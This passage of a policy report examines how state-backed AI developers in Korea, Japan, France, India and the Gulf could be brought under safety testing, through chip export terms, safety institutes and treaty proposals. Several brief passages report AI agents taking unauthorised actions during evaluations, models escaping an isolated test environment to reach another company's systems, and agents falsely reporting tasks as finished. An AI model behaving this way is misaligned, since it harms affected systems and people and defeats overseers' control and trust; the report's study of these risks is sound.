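All these controls depend mainly on where the chips are. An Emirati company that trains a model in California or France does not need a licence to export chips to the Gulf, so it can avoid even the security terms. G42 already uses the Condor Galaxy machines in the United States, and MGX is paying for capacity in France.

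### Korea, India, Japan and France

Korea, India, Japan and France do not face comparable terms. Commerce mostly enforces its licence requirement for advanced chips only in certain country groups, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains. The four are not in those groups, nor are they among the countries that the November rule added because of the risk of diversion (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand).

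Data centres in the four countries must follow the new rule on Chinese customers, but this would not affect a Korean company training its own model. Korea can therefore buy its 10,000 Vera Rubin chips without promising Washington anything about the frontier project, although the rule lets the Commerce secretary add countries to the list.

### How strong the lever is

Export licences are arguably the strongest means outsiders have of influencing Gulf AI developers. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has a binding law on severe AI risks, and neither is known to attach safety terms to its own AI funding. Both depend on American chips, and G42's removal of Chinese equipment shows that the prospect of access to those chips can persuade a company to make expensive changes. A requirement to test models would cost a company far less than replacing its hardware.

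One objection is that the United States uses its control over chips for its own commercial and military aims. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the July change by citing the UAE's status as a defence partner and its support during the American military campaign against Iran. The rule also mentions more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. A country can gain better access to chips through such support and investment without making its AI any safer.

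MGX paid for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the July rule and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it. This does not show that the investment influenced the rule, but the connection makes it harder to trust Commerce to put safety ahead of a sale.

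The Commerce Department also does not reliably put security ahead of sales. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that four Chinese companies highlighted in a congressional committee's report were all on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies. If the department approves chips for the country it worries about most, it may be reluctant to lose an Emirati sale over a missing safety test.

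Chip export licences could still be useful for AI safety even if Washington's aims are selfish. The United States would have its own reasons to worry about a powerful hacking model that anyone could download, wherever it came from, and it would have more influence over G42 than over most developers. The harder political problem is that federal law does not require American companies to test their models before release. If Washington demanded such tests of G42 alone, the Emiratis could reasonably suspect that it wanted to slow down a competitor.

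The other main objection is that one government can change the terms whenever it likes, as it did with access to Anthropic's models in June. Chips already in Abu Dhabi are harder to take away than access to a model on an American server, but future chip shipments could be cut off just as easily as that access. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access to frontier AI.

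Such guarantees would help Gulf companies plan, but would also weaken the threat that makes companies comply with licence terms. A fixed list of safety duties, with continued supply for companies that meet them, would avoid much of this problem. The present system gives neither side that certainty. Commerce must decide by April 2027 whether to keep G42's exemption, and it could then require tests of G42's models or renew the exemption without asking about them.

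## How safety institutes test state-backed models

By August 2026, Korea's AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 models, none of them before release. It has published full named results for only one Korean model. The institutes in Korea, Japan, France and India cannot demand access to a model or block its release. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have no known public body that tests models for severe risks. Mistral Large is the only state-backed model known to have gone through a joint international test, which checked its safeguards in different languages.

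### Korea's institute

Korea's AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a public laboratory under the science ministry, with plans to employ about 30 people. Its legal basis is Article 12 of the AI Basic Act (quoted in Korea AISI, 2025), which puts it under the science minister and defines its purpose as protecting people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks. Its listed tasks include analysing risks and researching test methods, but no developer has to hand over a model.

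Korea AISI looks for severe dangers. Its *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples of risks that need to be managed at the national level: models that could help someone make or acquire chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves.

Korea's AI safety institute tested 42 models, Korean and foreign, between January 2025 and April 2026. 이 reported that in May 2026 the institute published the models' names and the test categories but no results. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* reported in August that no developer had given the institute a model to check for hacking ability before release. Korea had no legal or institutional channel for receiving models early, and the science ministry did not answer when asked whether it would create one.

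Testing before release matters most for the teams in Korea's national project, because they publish their models' weights and cannot withdraw a model if the safety institute later finds it dangerous.

In late November, Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, told 김 that access to unreleased models was still a problem to solve. Kim said companies do not grant access just because the institute wants to test something, so Korea has to secure it through diplomacy and new rules. Kim also stressed that the institute supplies evidence but cannot approve or stop a release, which is up to the company and the government.

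Kim said the institute ran a safety evaluation for the national model project and took part in assessments before Kakao and the National Assembly started using AI. Such pre-adoption assessments are useful, but the underlying models may already have been public for months. The evaluation for the national project probably also came after release, since LG and SK Telecom released their second models in July 2026 and the ministry announced the results of that round in August. It is also unclear what the institute's findings were used for. Safety counted for about 2 points in 100 in the published scores, which did not list the findings separately.

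The institute's best-documented agreements are with American companies. The ministry signed memorandums with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and Anthropic on 18 June, and the institute signed its own with OpenAI on 17 June. OpenAI and the institute will share test methods and evaluate models in Korean. The Anthropic agreement includes adversarial tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating software themselves. The reported terms do not include access to models before release.

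Agents are also expensive to test. To learn whether a model can break into a network, testers have to run a full attack in a simulated environment many times. Kim has asked the government for a test site, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share. Isolation is useful because agents can take unauthorised action during tests. In July 2026 the British institute disclosed nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. Two frontier developers published similar accounts that month, and some of the actions affected real systems and people.

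### The Kanana evaluation

On 29 December 2025 the ministry published Korea's first safety evaluation of a domestic model, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. Edaily reported that the ministry and the institute ran the evaluation with the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a Korean standards body. Kanana scored higher than Mistral 0.3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 on various safety benchmarks, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025).

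The comparison favored Kakao. The three models are similar in size, but Meta and Mistral released theirs in 2024, and safeguards have generally improved since. None of the three is large enough to be a likely source of severe risk. Kakao's is the only Korean model with published results, and the national model project did not pay for it. Kakao has no team in the project, although it hosts some of the state's chips.

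Kakao ran a later test itself and announced in August 2026 that two models from its open-source Kanana-2 series had come first among models of similar size. The test used AssurAI, a benchmark of Korean-language risks that Kakao had developed with TTA and the university KAIST in a ministry project, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*. A benchmark that reflects Korean culture fills a gap, but Kakao helped write this one, which gives it an advantage over Google and Alibaba.

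The ministry defends its record by noting that governments rarely publish evaluations of commercial models. It told Money Today that Britain had published them only in two joint projects with the United States, and that Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia had never published any. The British count looks too low, because the same article describes a British report on an OpenAI model. Still, the ministry is right that Korea has been more open than most.

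The institute promised in June 2026 to publish more. Kim said it would release as much as possible unless the company objected, and might hide a model's name if the company asked. This is a large exception because a company whose model did badly on a weapons test would have the most reason to object.

### Japan

Japan's AI Safety Institute mostly writes guidance. According to its annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), it had about 30 staff in March 2026, including part-timers, compared with about 200 at the British institute and about 60 at the American one. The Cabinet Office and other ministries direct its work. It has published guides to evaluation and to red-teaming, and in September 2025 it released a free tool that companies can use to test their own systems.

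The institute's annual report lists the ability to evaluate models in-house as a future aim, which probably explains why the institute has no known published evaluation of a Japanese developer's model. In its December 2025 AI plan, the government aimed to double the institute's staff soon and eventually match the staff size of Britain's institute.

For now, AISI Japan relies heavily on developers. It set up a task force of about ten companies to improve its evaluation tool. Its *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版） 概要* (2026) lists SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI subsidiary, among them. SoftBank is also due to take part in Japan's planned national model company, so its staff are helping to shape a tool that may later test their own group's model.

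The National Institute of Informatics has a similar double role. It built LLM-jp-3 172B, one of Japan's largest openly released models, and is one of the safety institute's five partner agencies. AISI Japan's *AIパートナーシップにおけるAIの安全性に係る取組の紹介* (2025) shows the informatics institute working on both an open Japanese model and the data for testing such models. A small safety institute could hardly manage without this expertise, and researchers who build models often know best where those models fail. But the arrangement means that Japan has few testers who do not also build models.

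### France and India

The French government created its institute, INESIA, in January 2025 as a partnership of existing bodies, without a legal structure of its own. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat steers it with the economy ministry's directorate for business. Four public bodies do the technical work: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the research institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a team that analyses digital platforms.

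INESIA cannot require Mistral to hand over a model, and it is not known to have published an evaluation of one for severe risks. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself, so Mistral is the only state-backed developer in the five cases whose home regulator can require a test. AISI Japan puts the AI Office's staff at about 60, and they have to cover every large developer that sells in Europe.

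The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025, works mainly through universities and research centres that carry out its projects. It is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the program that gave Sarvam its chips. The mission's original budget set aside about 205 million rupees (roughly $2.5 million) for safe and trusted AI, less than half a percent of the 45.6 billion rupees it set aside for computing. The institute has no power over model releases and is not known to have published a test of a Sarvam model.

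### The Gulf

The UAE's closest equivalent to a testing body is a private foundation for responsible AI, which Microsoft and G42 set up in Abu Dhabi in 2025 with support from MBZUAI. G42 and MBZUAI both build models, so the foundation would have little independence in testing their models.

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority awards badges to organisations that follow its ethics principles. An organisation could earn one for good policies on privacy and fairness without anyone checking whether its model can write malware. The authority also promotes the Saudi AI industry, so it would face the same conflict of interest as Korea's science ministry if it began testing HUMAIN's models.

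| Country | Testing body | Who directs it | Can it demand a model or stop a release? | Published results for a domestic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | AI Safety Institute | Science ministry | No | Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 (December 2025) |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, about 30 staff | Cabinet Office and ministries | No | None known |
| France | INESIA | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | No, but the EU's AI Office can | None known |
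| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission | No | None known |
| UAE | None known | – | – | None known |
| Saudi Arabia | None known | – | – | None known |

### How the United States and Britain test before release

American and British testers also depend on companies' consent, but companies usually give it. The arrangement dates from the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to UK AISI, the British institute, eleven countries and the leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed there to work together on safety evaluations.

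Money Today lists five companies that now take part in pre-release testing by the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta is not on the list, though its executives joined a White House meeting about such testing on 4 August 2026. At the meeting, officials proposed that companies give government testers up to 30 days with a closed model that poses significant national security risks, to measure its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

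Britain's institute has tested frontier models since November 2023 and has a budget of about £66 million a year. In one test, it had an OpenAI model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network before the model's public release. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed it in two of ten attempts.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. But even a modest rate is worrying, because an attacker can try again. At 20 percent, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five tries is:

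1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent

This kind of test gives a government much more information to act on than a safety score does, because it measures what a model can still do after someone removes its refusals.

The British and American institutes can also offer developers something in return, because they employ specialists in hacking and biological weapons and their governments hold classified knowledge that a company cannot get elsewhere. Korea's institute is still catching up with British methods, Kim told 김 (2026) in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*, so a Korean developer has less reason to volunteer its model.

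### Leaving out open-weight models

Participants at the August meeting also discussed leaving open-weight models out of the American tests. One reason to do so is that open models have usually trailed the best closed ones, so testers with limited time would learn more from the closed models. Another is that university groups and small companies publish many open models, and a 30-day wait would burden them.

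But the proposal would mainly test models that companies can still patch or switch off, and skip those they can't. It could also give developers a reason to publish their models' weights, since doing so would exempt them from the test.

The exemption would matter even more outside the United States, because most state-backed developers publish their models' weights. If Korea, India or the UAE copied the American design, most of their models would be exempt from testing. Korea's planned frontier model would also be exempt if the government decides to make it open.

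A better rule would base the length of testing on what a model can do. Testers could give every state-backed model a short screening test and reserve the long test for models that do well at hacking or biology. On Korea's planned cluster, a 30-day test might last longer than the main training run. Developers would surely complain, though 30 days is short compared with the months they spend preparing data and refining a model.

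### The international network

The safety institutes have worked together since November 2024, when they founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Korea AISI lists ten founding members: Korea, Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, the EU, France, Kenya, Canada and Australia. Britain coordinates the network, which its members renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025.

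The network still had ten members at the end of 2025. Neither India nor any Gulf state was a founding member, and there is no sign that any has joined since. India hosted the network's fifth meeting during its AI summit in February 2026, where the members published a paper on where they agree and disagree on evaluating AI. Korea, Japan and France can therefore compare methods with counterparts abroad. The Emirati and Saudi developers, who may soon have far more chips than Korean developers, have no national institute in the network.

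The members have run three joint exercises, mostly to find out how to test models well:

- **November 2024, general methods.** The United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan led the work. The testers used Meta's Llama 3.1 to compare methods for measuring academic knowledge, invented answers and ability in several languages. Small differences in how they set up a test changed the results.
- **February 2025, languages.** The testers put thousands of harmful requests to Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Korean, Japanese, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against deliberate attempts to get round them. The automated graders made enough mistakes that people had to check them.
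- **July 2025, agents.** One part tested whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and another tested hacking skills. Agents behaved safely less often than the chatbots in the language exercise had, and their results depended heavily on technical settings such as the number of attempts.

AISI Japan's *共同テスト演習の評価レポートが公表されました* announced the reports on the language and agent exercises and gave the number of participating countries as ten. In early 2026, Korea and Singapore also ran their own test of whether agents leak private data while following ordinary instructions. Some agents that were good at the task still handled the data badly. Others reported a job as finished when they had not used the tools it required. The report identifies the models only by letter.

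Mistral Large is the only model in these exercises that clearly came from a state-backed developer, because the French public bank Bpifrance owns shares in Mistral. MLex's *Google, Mistral AI models tested for language, cultural risks* lists Britain, Japan, Singapore and Korea as testers. These governments tested the model after Mistral had released it, and measured whether it refused harmful requests in different languages. They did not measure how much it could help an attacker who had removed its safeguards.

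Even so, the exercise is a useful precedent because it shows that institutes can test another member's state-backed model without a diplomatic dispute, at least when the stakes are low and the weights are already public. It also shows why several countries should take part, since a British team would struggle to notice a bad answer in Korean. Kim points out that the same model can get different safety results in Korean and English.

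On 21 September 2026 OpenAI proposed using the network to share evaluation results and agree on common standards. A shared standard would save companies from repeating similar tests in every country, which Kim also wants to avoid. It would have more authority if governments rather than developers wrote it. Jeon Jong-hong, a standards researcher at the laboratory that houses Korea's institute, told Kim that a document does not become a standard just because OpenAI or Anthropic calls it one.

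### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

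The G20 includes India and Saudi Arabia, which are not in the testing network, along with Korea, Japan, France and the EU. The UAE is not a member, but a host can invite it as a guest. The United States and China are also members, which makes a detailed agreement harder to reach.

The part on independent checks would matter most for state-backed developers. It could mean testing by someone other than the developer or, more strictly, by someone other than the government that funded the model. An institute inside a science ministry would meet only the looser standard. Britain has not published a text that settles which applies, and it may have trouble asking for much. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so Britain would be urging others to accept checks that its own law does not yet require.

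### Testing a model that the ministry paid for

Korea's science ministry runs the safety institute, pays for the national models and plans to invest in the frontier project. The British and American institutes largely avoid this conflict of interest because private investors pay for the models they test, so their good record is weak evidence that Korea's institute would be equally frank about a model the state partly owns.

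Korea AISI promises in *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* to evaluate AI risks and to help Korean AI companies compete and expand abroad. Japan's institute has a similar mix of goals. Its director, Murakami Akiko, describes the aim as making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI in the slides *AISIの活動紹介* (村上, 2026). These goals are compatible when safety testing helps a company win customers, but they conflict when a test would delay a national model that is already behind its rivals.

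The conflict may already have affected what Korea publishes. Unnamed people in the industry told 이 that the institute had kept its results private partly because they would expose the gap between foreign models and Korean ones, including those from the national project. This is guesswork, and the institute may just as plausibly have kept the results private so that companies would keep cooperating. But the only Korean model with published results beat its foreign rivals.

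A ministry would struggle to fake the result of a hacking test on an open-weight model, because outsiders could repeat the test after release. It could much more freely choose which dangers to test for, how hard to try, when to publish and whether to go ahead despite a bad result. Pressure is most likely to work on those choices. Like almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues studied, the institute has no legal power to resist it.

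As the funder, though, the ministry could make the chips and shares conditional on access for the institute, which Kim has been unable to get by asking. A foreign institute can't impose that condition on a Korean developer. The ministry's funding creates its conflict of interest but also gives it the power to insist on a test, so Korea would lose its best chance of testing the model early if it took the ministry out of the process altogether.

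If another member of the network tested the model, the ministry would have less influence over choices such as which tests to run. British testers have more experience than Korean testers and no stake in the Korean model's success. They could choose the tests, or at least record that the Korean institute had left out an important one. Kim told British officials in August that Korea would participate actively if the institutes evaluated models together.

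Testing by a foreign institute is difficult because it requires trust. Vice minister Ryu has called the planned frontier model a national security asset, and a foreign tester would learn what it can attack and how to defeat its safeguards. Britain is also a close intelligence partner of the United States, which cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June. Sending the weights abroad would add another place where they could be stolen. The sealed test site that Kim has requested would ease these worries, since British or Singaporean testers could work there without taking the weights home.

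Korea has its own reason to accept outside testers. Kim would like Korea to one day be the neutral country that tests American and Chinese models, but calls this a hope for now because Korea first needs stronger models and better testing skills. Washington and Beijing would also have little reason to open their models to Korean testers if Korea refused outside testing of its own.

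## Proposals for bringing new developers under safety rules

Korea expects to pick the winner of its frontier project around February 2027. It could put the project under safety rules by writing them into the award before then, without a new law or another government's consent. Three other proposals would need more cooperation: several countries could pool their money in one laboratory, governments could buy access to foreign models instead of training their own, or the countries that make AI chips could sell them only to states with safety rules.

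### Attach safety terms to public chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that companies be allowed to build up large stocks of advanced chips only if they accept oversight, which would tighten in four phases. Companies would assess the risks before a large training run, protect the model to a set security level, report how they use their data centres, and let outsiders test the model before release.

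Belfield has regulators in mind, but a government that pays for the chips can ask for the same things by contract. A clause for an award of 10,000 chips could look like this:

| When | What the developer must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first chips arrive | Publish a safety framework with thresholds for biological weapons, hacking and loss of human control | The national safety institute and a foreign one |
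| Before any training run above 10²⁵ operations | Submit a risk assessment and the planned training compute | The two institutes, using chip-use records from the data centre |
| Throughout | Protect the weights against criminals and insiders; report serious incidents within 24 hours | An independent security auditor |
| At least 30 days before any release | Give testers the model, including a version that does not refuse requests | The two institutes |
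| If the model crosses a threshold | Keep the weights private, and offer the model only with safeguards that the testers consider adequate | A panel that the funding ministry does not appoint |

A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would exempt small experiments but cover every serious training run, since Korea's planned cluster could perform that many operations in about two days. The total should include the compute used to train any existing model the developer starts from.

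The security duty would be demanding. It matches level 3 of a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached that level. The requirement in the last row would also have to override any promise to publish the weights.

The ministry could deliver the chips in four batches of 2,500 and withhold the next batch if the developer skipped its tests. The developer could still train a dangerous model early, because a single batch could perform 5 × 10²⁵ operations in about six weeks. If the state buys shares instead of lending chips, the same duties would have to go into the shareholder agreement.

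Such a clause would cover the Korean winner. India could use it for Sarvam, and Japan for the planned Japanese model company. Abu Dhabi and Riyadh could impose the same terms on the companies they own or fund. The clause would not cover Mistral's own clusters, or a company like Naver if it trained a model without state support.

The developer would probably object that the tests slow down a company that is already behind, while anyone can download a stronger Chinese model. This is a good objection for today's Korean models. The clause could answer it by borrowing a rule from G42's framework, which lets a model skip the full tests if it scores below another model that evaluators have already found safe. The heavy duties would then start only once the developer's model scored at least as high as that one.

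The tests would also be cheap compared with the chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing and a supply of skilled staff would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. At $35 million, the annual cost would be 1 percent of what Korea plans to invest in the project.

The timing of the safety terms matters more than the cost. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns that a government that has put hundreds of millions into a national AI company will keep giving it more time because admitting failure is embarrassing. Leicht uses this to argue against funding such companies, but it is also a reason to settle the safety terms before awarding the money.

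### Build one multinational laboratory

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by an Oxford research group, proposes that countries outside the United States and China train frontier models together. Members would provide money, chips, data or staff, and their rights to use the models could depend on how much they contribute. Their joint laboratory would have a few core sites and could start by using existing public supercomputers.

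The economic argument is that training is a fixed cost, while the cost of running a model grows with the number of users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. The members would train the model together, and each would run it in its own country.

According to the blueprint, the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025. China had the equivalent of 231,000, and the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 combined, though such figures go out of date quickly. Korea's planned 10,000 chips would equal about 40,000 H100s at 16-bit speed, or about half that G7 total.

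The blueprint projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These projections extend past growth of 2.4 times a year for runs and 1.9 times for clusters, and the blueprint advises treating them with caution. Europe's five planned "gigafactories" would add at least 500,000 chips, so on these numbers the members could afford a frontier training run.

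A laboratory needs much more than one training run to stay at the frontier. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) puts the full cost at about $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for about 3 million chips, six times the number planned for the gigafactories, and the data centres to hold them. Another $65 billion would go on staff and $80 billion on keeping the support of voters and industries. Leicht admits that the numbers could be far off, but they include the costs of experiments, salaries and political support, which the blueprint's projections leave out.

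The blueprint's assumptions about staff are also optimistic. According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers have ties to countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes anyone who was born elsewhere and now works for an American company. A new laboratory would have to persuade those people to leave their jobs.

The effect on safety depends mostly on whether the members close their own projects. If Korea, Japan and France joined and all stopped training large models at home, the number of developers would fall from three to one. If they kept training their own, it would rise to four, and the joint project would be the strongest of them.

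The blueprint does not require members to stop training their own models, but it predicts that their companies will concentrate on adapting the shared model and building products with it. Fewer models might then be trained from scratch, but many more companies could hold a very capable one and retrain it. Belfield, who proposes a similar project led by the United States, would send the weights only to licensed bodies and monitor them for copying and dangerous retraining. In Belfield's version, the remaining private and national projects would eventually join because chip makers would sell their best chips to the joint project first.

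Leicht expects a smaller membership, with the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely founders. Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably stay out to protect their ties with Washington. The new laboratory would buy and absorb companies such as Mistral and Canada's Cohere. If Leicht is right, pooling would replace two developers behind the frontier with one at it. Korea's project and the Gulf companies would carry on as before.

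That could still be an improvement, because a laboratory based in the EU would have to follow the safety duties in the EU's AI Act. The laboratory would also be hard to run in secret because, as Belfield points out, the partners would have to tell one another when a large training run was due to start and how much compute it would use.

The main danger is that the members would be in a hurry, because they would be spending hundreds of billions to catch up with American companies and each extra test would delay the result. The blueprint promises responsible development, but it sets no capability thresholds, names no outside tester, and leaves members free to publish the weights. The founding agreement would need to settle all three points and ideally require members to give up their own large training runs.

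### Buy access and govern how people use it

A government that buys frontier AI from abroad doesn't create a new developer to supervise. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in using frontier AI in government and business. Leicht thinks they cannot build it because they lack the capital, energy, chips and talent, and the large sales that pay for the next model. Even their most ambitious projects aim for the computing capacity the United States had a year earlier.

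Leicht would have governments sign long-term agreements with several foreign developers. The agreements would cover the government's own use and guarantee terms for the country's companies. They would guard against three risks:

- **Rising prices.** Software that works with several models lets customers switch suppliers.
- **Shortages.** A supplier may want its scarce chips for its own training runs, so buyers should spread their orders across countries and run some models at home.
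- **A complete cut-off.** Secure domestic data centres could run models for national security work, and a weaker model from an ally, such as one of Mistral's, could serve as a fallback.

A government could add safety terms to the same contracts, such as early access to models for its safety institute, tests in its own language and prompt notice of incidents. Korea's institute has asked for early access to models without getting it, but a country buying AI for its whole public sector would have more to offer developers.

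Control over use has limits, though. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that much of the near-term risk comes from how organisations deploy and contain AI, which they can improve without owning a frontier model. That is true of the AI agents a country runs itself, but this failure happened inside an American developer, where a foreign customer has no authority.

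The cut-off of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is the obvious argument against relying on imports. Buying from several American companies would not have helped much, because the US government also limited the release of OpenAI's new model that month. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* notes that a few American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model even before the cut-off, and predicts similar delays in future. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, argues that closer integration with American laboratories would leave Europe more dependent on them, and rejects the premise that frontier models are the source of all value.

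Some governments will build their own models regardless of the contract terms. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States, because Washington could deny access to GPS in a crisis.

Leicht took the cut seriously enough to work out, a few days later, what the alternative would take. *The Moonshot* argues that if Washington keeps the best models to itself and those models decide economic and military power, only a true frontier laboratory would be enough. A "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind, would fail because it could no longer see or copy the models it was following. If access stays open, the essay argues, a country is better off buying. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a podcast summary, presents this as a call to build. Leicht is more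 doubtful in the essay itself, where he expects governments to go back to managing their dependence.

If Leicht is right, Korea's frontier project has the wrong goal, because it seeks only to come close to the best Chinese models. But the argument leaves out short interruptions. The June controls lasted 18 days, and a weaker domestic model could have kept many services running. Woodward and Rogoyski note that much cyber defence work, such as sorting logs and deciding what to patch first, does not need a frontier model.

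A country can also use a model trained elsewhere as its fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a government could run open or licensed models for its sensitive work for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They advise keeping copies of the weights, because by July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open models. Running existing models would give a government much of the security it wants at a small fraction of the cost of Korea's project, without creating a new frontier developer. It is probably the best choice for countries that have not yet committed to building their own.

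### Trade chips for safety duties

Belfield's most ambitious proposal would use chip exports to spread safety rules to countries that have none. It would take four steps:

1. The safety institutes agree on how to test models. Their network grows into an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets standards and checks whether countries meet them.
2. Chip makers give every advanced chip an identity number and record each sale in a shared register. Inspectors make random checks.
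3. Makers build security features into new chips. One would confirm a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply.
4. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, exporting countries stop selling large quantities of advanced chips to any country that does not meet the agency's standards.

Only a few exporters would have to join, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in making these chips. Japan and Korea would help write rules that also applied to their own national projects.

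The agreement would make the biggest difference in the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates would have to legally require risk assessments and outside tests before G42 could buy many more chips, and Saudi Arabia would have to do the same for HUMAIN. Stockpiling chips would not let them avoid the rules for long.

Belfield expects both countries to resent the agreement, which would divide the world into states that may build advanced AI and states that may not, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with nuclear weapons. After June 2026, the two countries could also doubt that Washington would use its power fairly. The United States has no federal testing requirement, so it might fail the standard it was enforcing.

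The Gulf states already depend on American decisions about chips. A treaty could instead guarantee supply to every country that met its conditions, and a country that fell short could regain access by improving its rules. This would be fair only if the United States accepted the same obligations.

The proposal also depends on dangerous models needing enormous compute. Belfield focuses on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and expects the largest clusters to hold tens of millions of H100-equivalents by 2030. Korea's planned cluster would be less than 1 percent of that size, yet it might train a model about as dangerous as the ones the United States restricted in June. The agreement would therefore have to cover much smaller purchases than Belfield had in mind. Belfield accepts that the case for the agreement weakens if better methods greatly reduce the compute a frontier model needs.

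It would also take a long time. The International Atomic Energy Agency agreed on its model inspection rules about thirteen years after it was founded, and Belfield thinks the AI version could take years or decades. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a short and probably shrinking period in which the United States can shape how AI spreads. The US Commerce Department could ask for some of these duties sooner, when G42's exemption comes up for renewal in April 2027.

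### How the choice depends on the pace of AI

Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment describe four scenarios, based on how fast frontier AI advances and how far the best models are ahead of cheaper ones: "Chokepoint World", "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has the motive and the means to keep the best models to itself.

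The Carnegie scenarios are about national strategy, but the same two variables affect which safety proposal would work best:

| Progress | Gap | Most useful proposal | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Chips for safety duties | The most dangerous models need huge numbers of chips, so chip controls reach everyone who can build them |
| Slow | Large | One multinational laboratory | A latecomer has time to catch up, and one laboratory costs less than several |
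| Fast | Small | Safety terms on public chips | A modest cluster can produce a dangerous model that an international agreement might miss |
| Slow | Small | Buying access | Cheap models are nearly as good as the best, and customers can easily switch |

AI models have quickly become better at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre compared the best public model of early 2026 with the best one from eighteen months earlier. The newer model completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company.

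The size of the gap between Chinese open models and the best closed models depends on the task. ORF Middle East, a research institute, judges that Chinese open models are now good enough for most business work. In July 2026, the British and American safety institutes tested the Chinese open model Kimi K3 and found a much larger gap in hacking. It completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a separate test with 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so in about 20 cases.

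The gap is therefore already small for a ministry that wants better translation, but large for one that wants a model to match Mythos.

Winter-Levy and his co-authors recommend finding a source of leverage in the chip supply chain to secure access to AI, and they consider such leverage useful in almost every scenario. Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could also use it to demand that the United States accept the same safety duties as its customers. A chip agreement has little chance unless the United States accepts those duties.

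Safety terms on public chips would be worthwhile in all four scenarios, because they impose little burden and apply to whatever the developer trains. They would matter least if progress were fast and the gap large, because a developer with 10,000 chips would then fall far behind.
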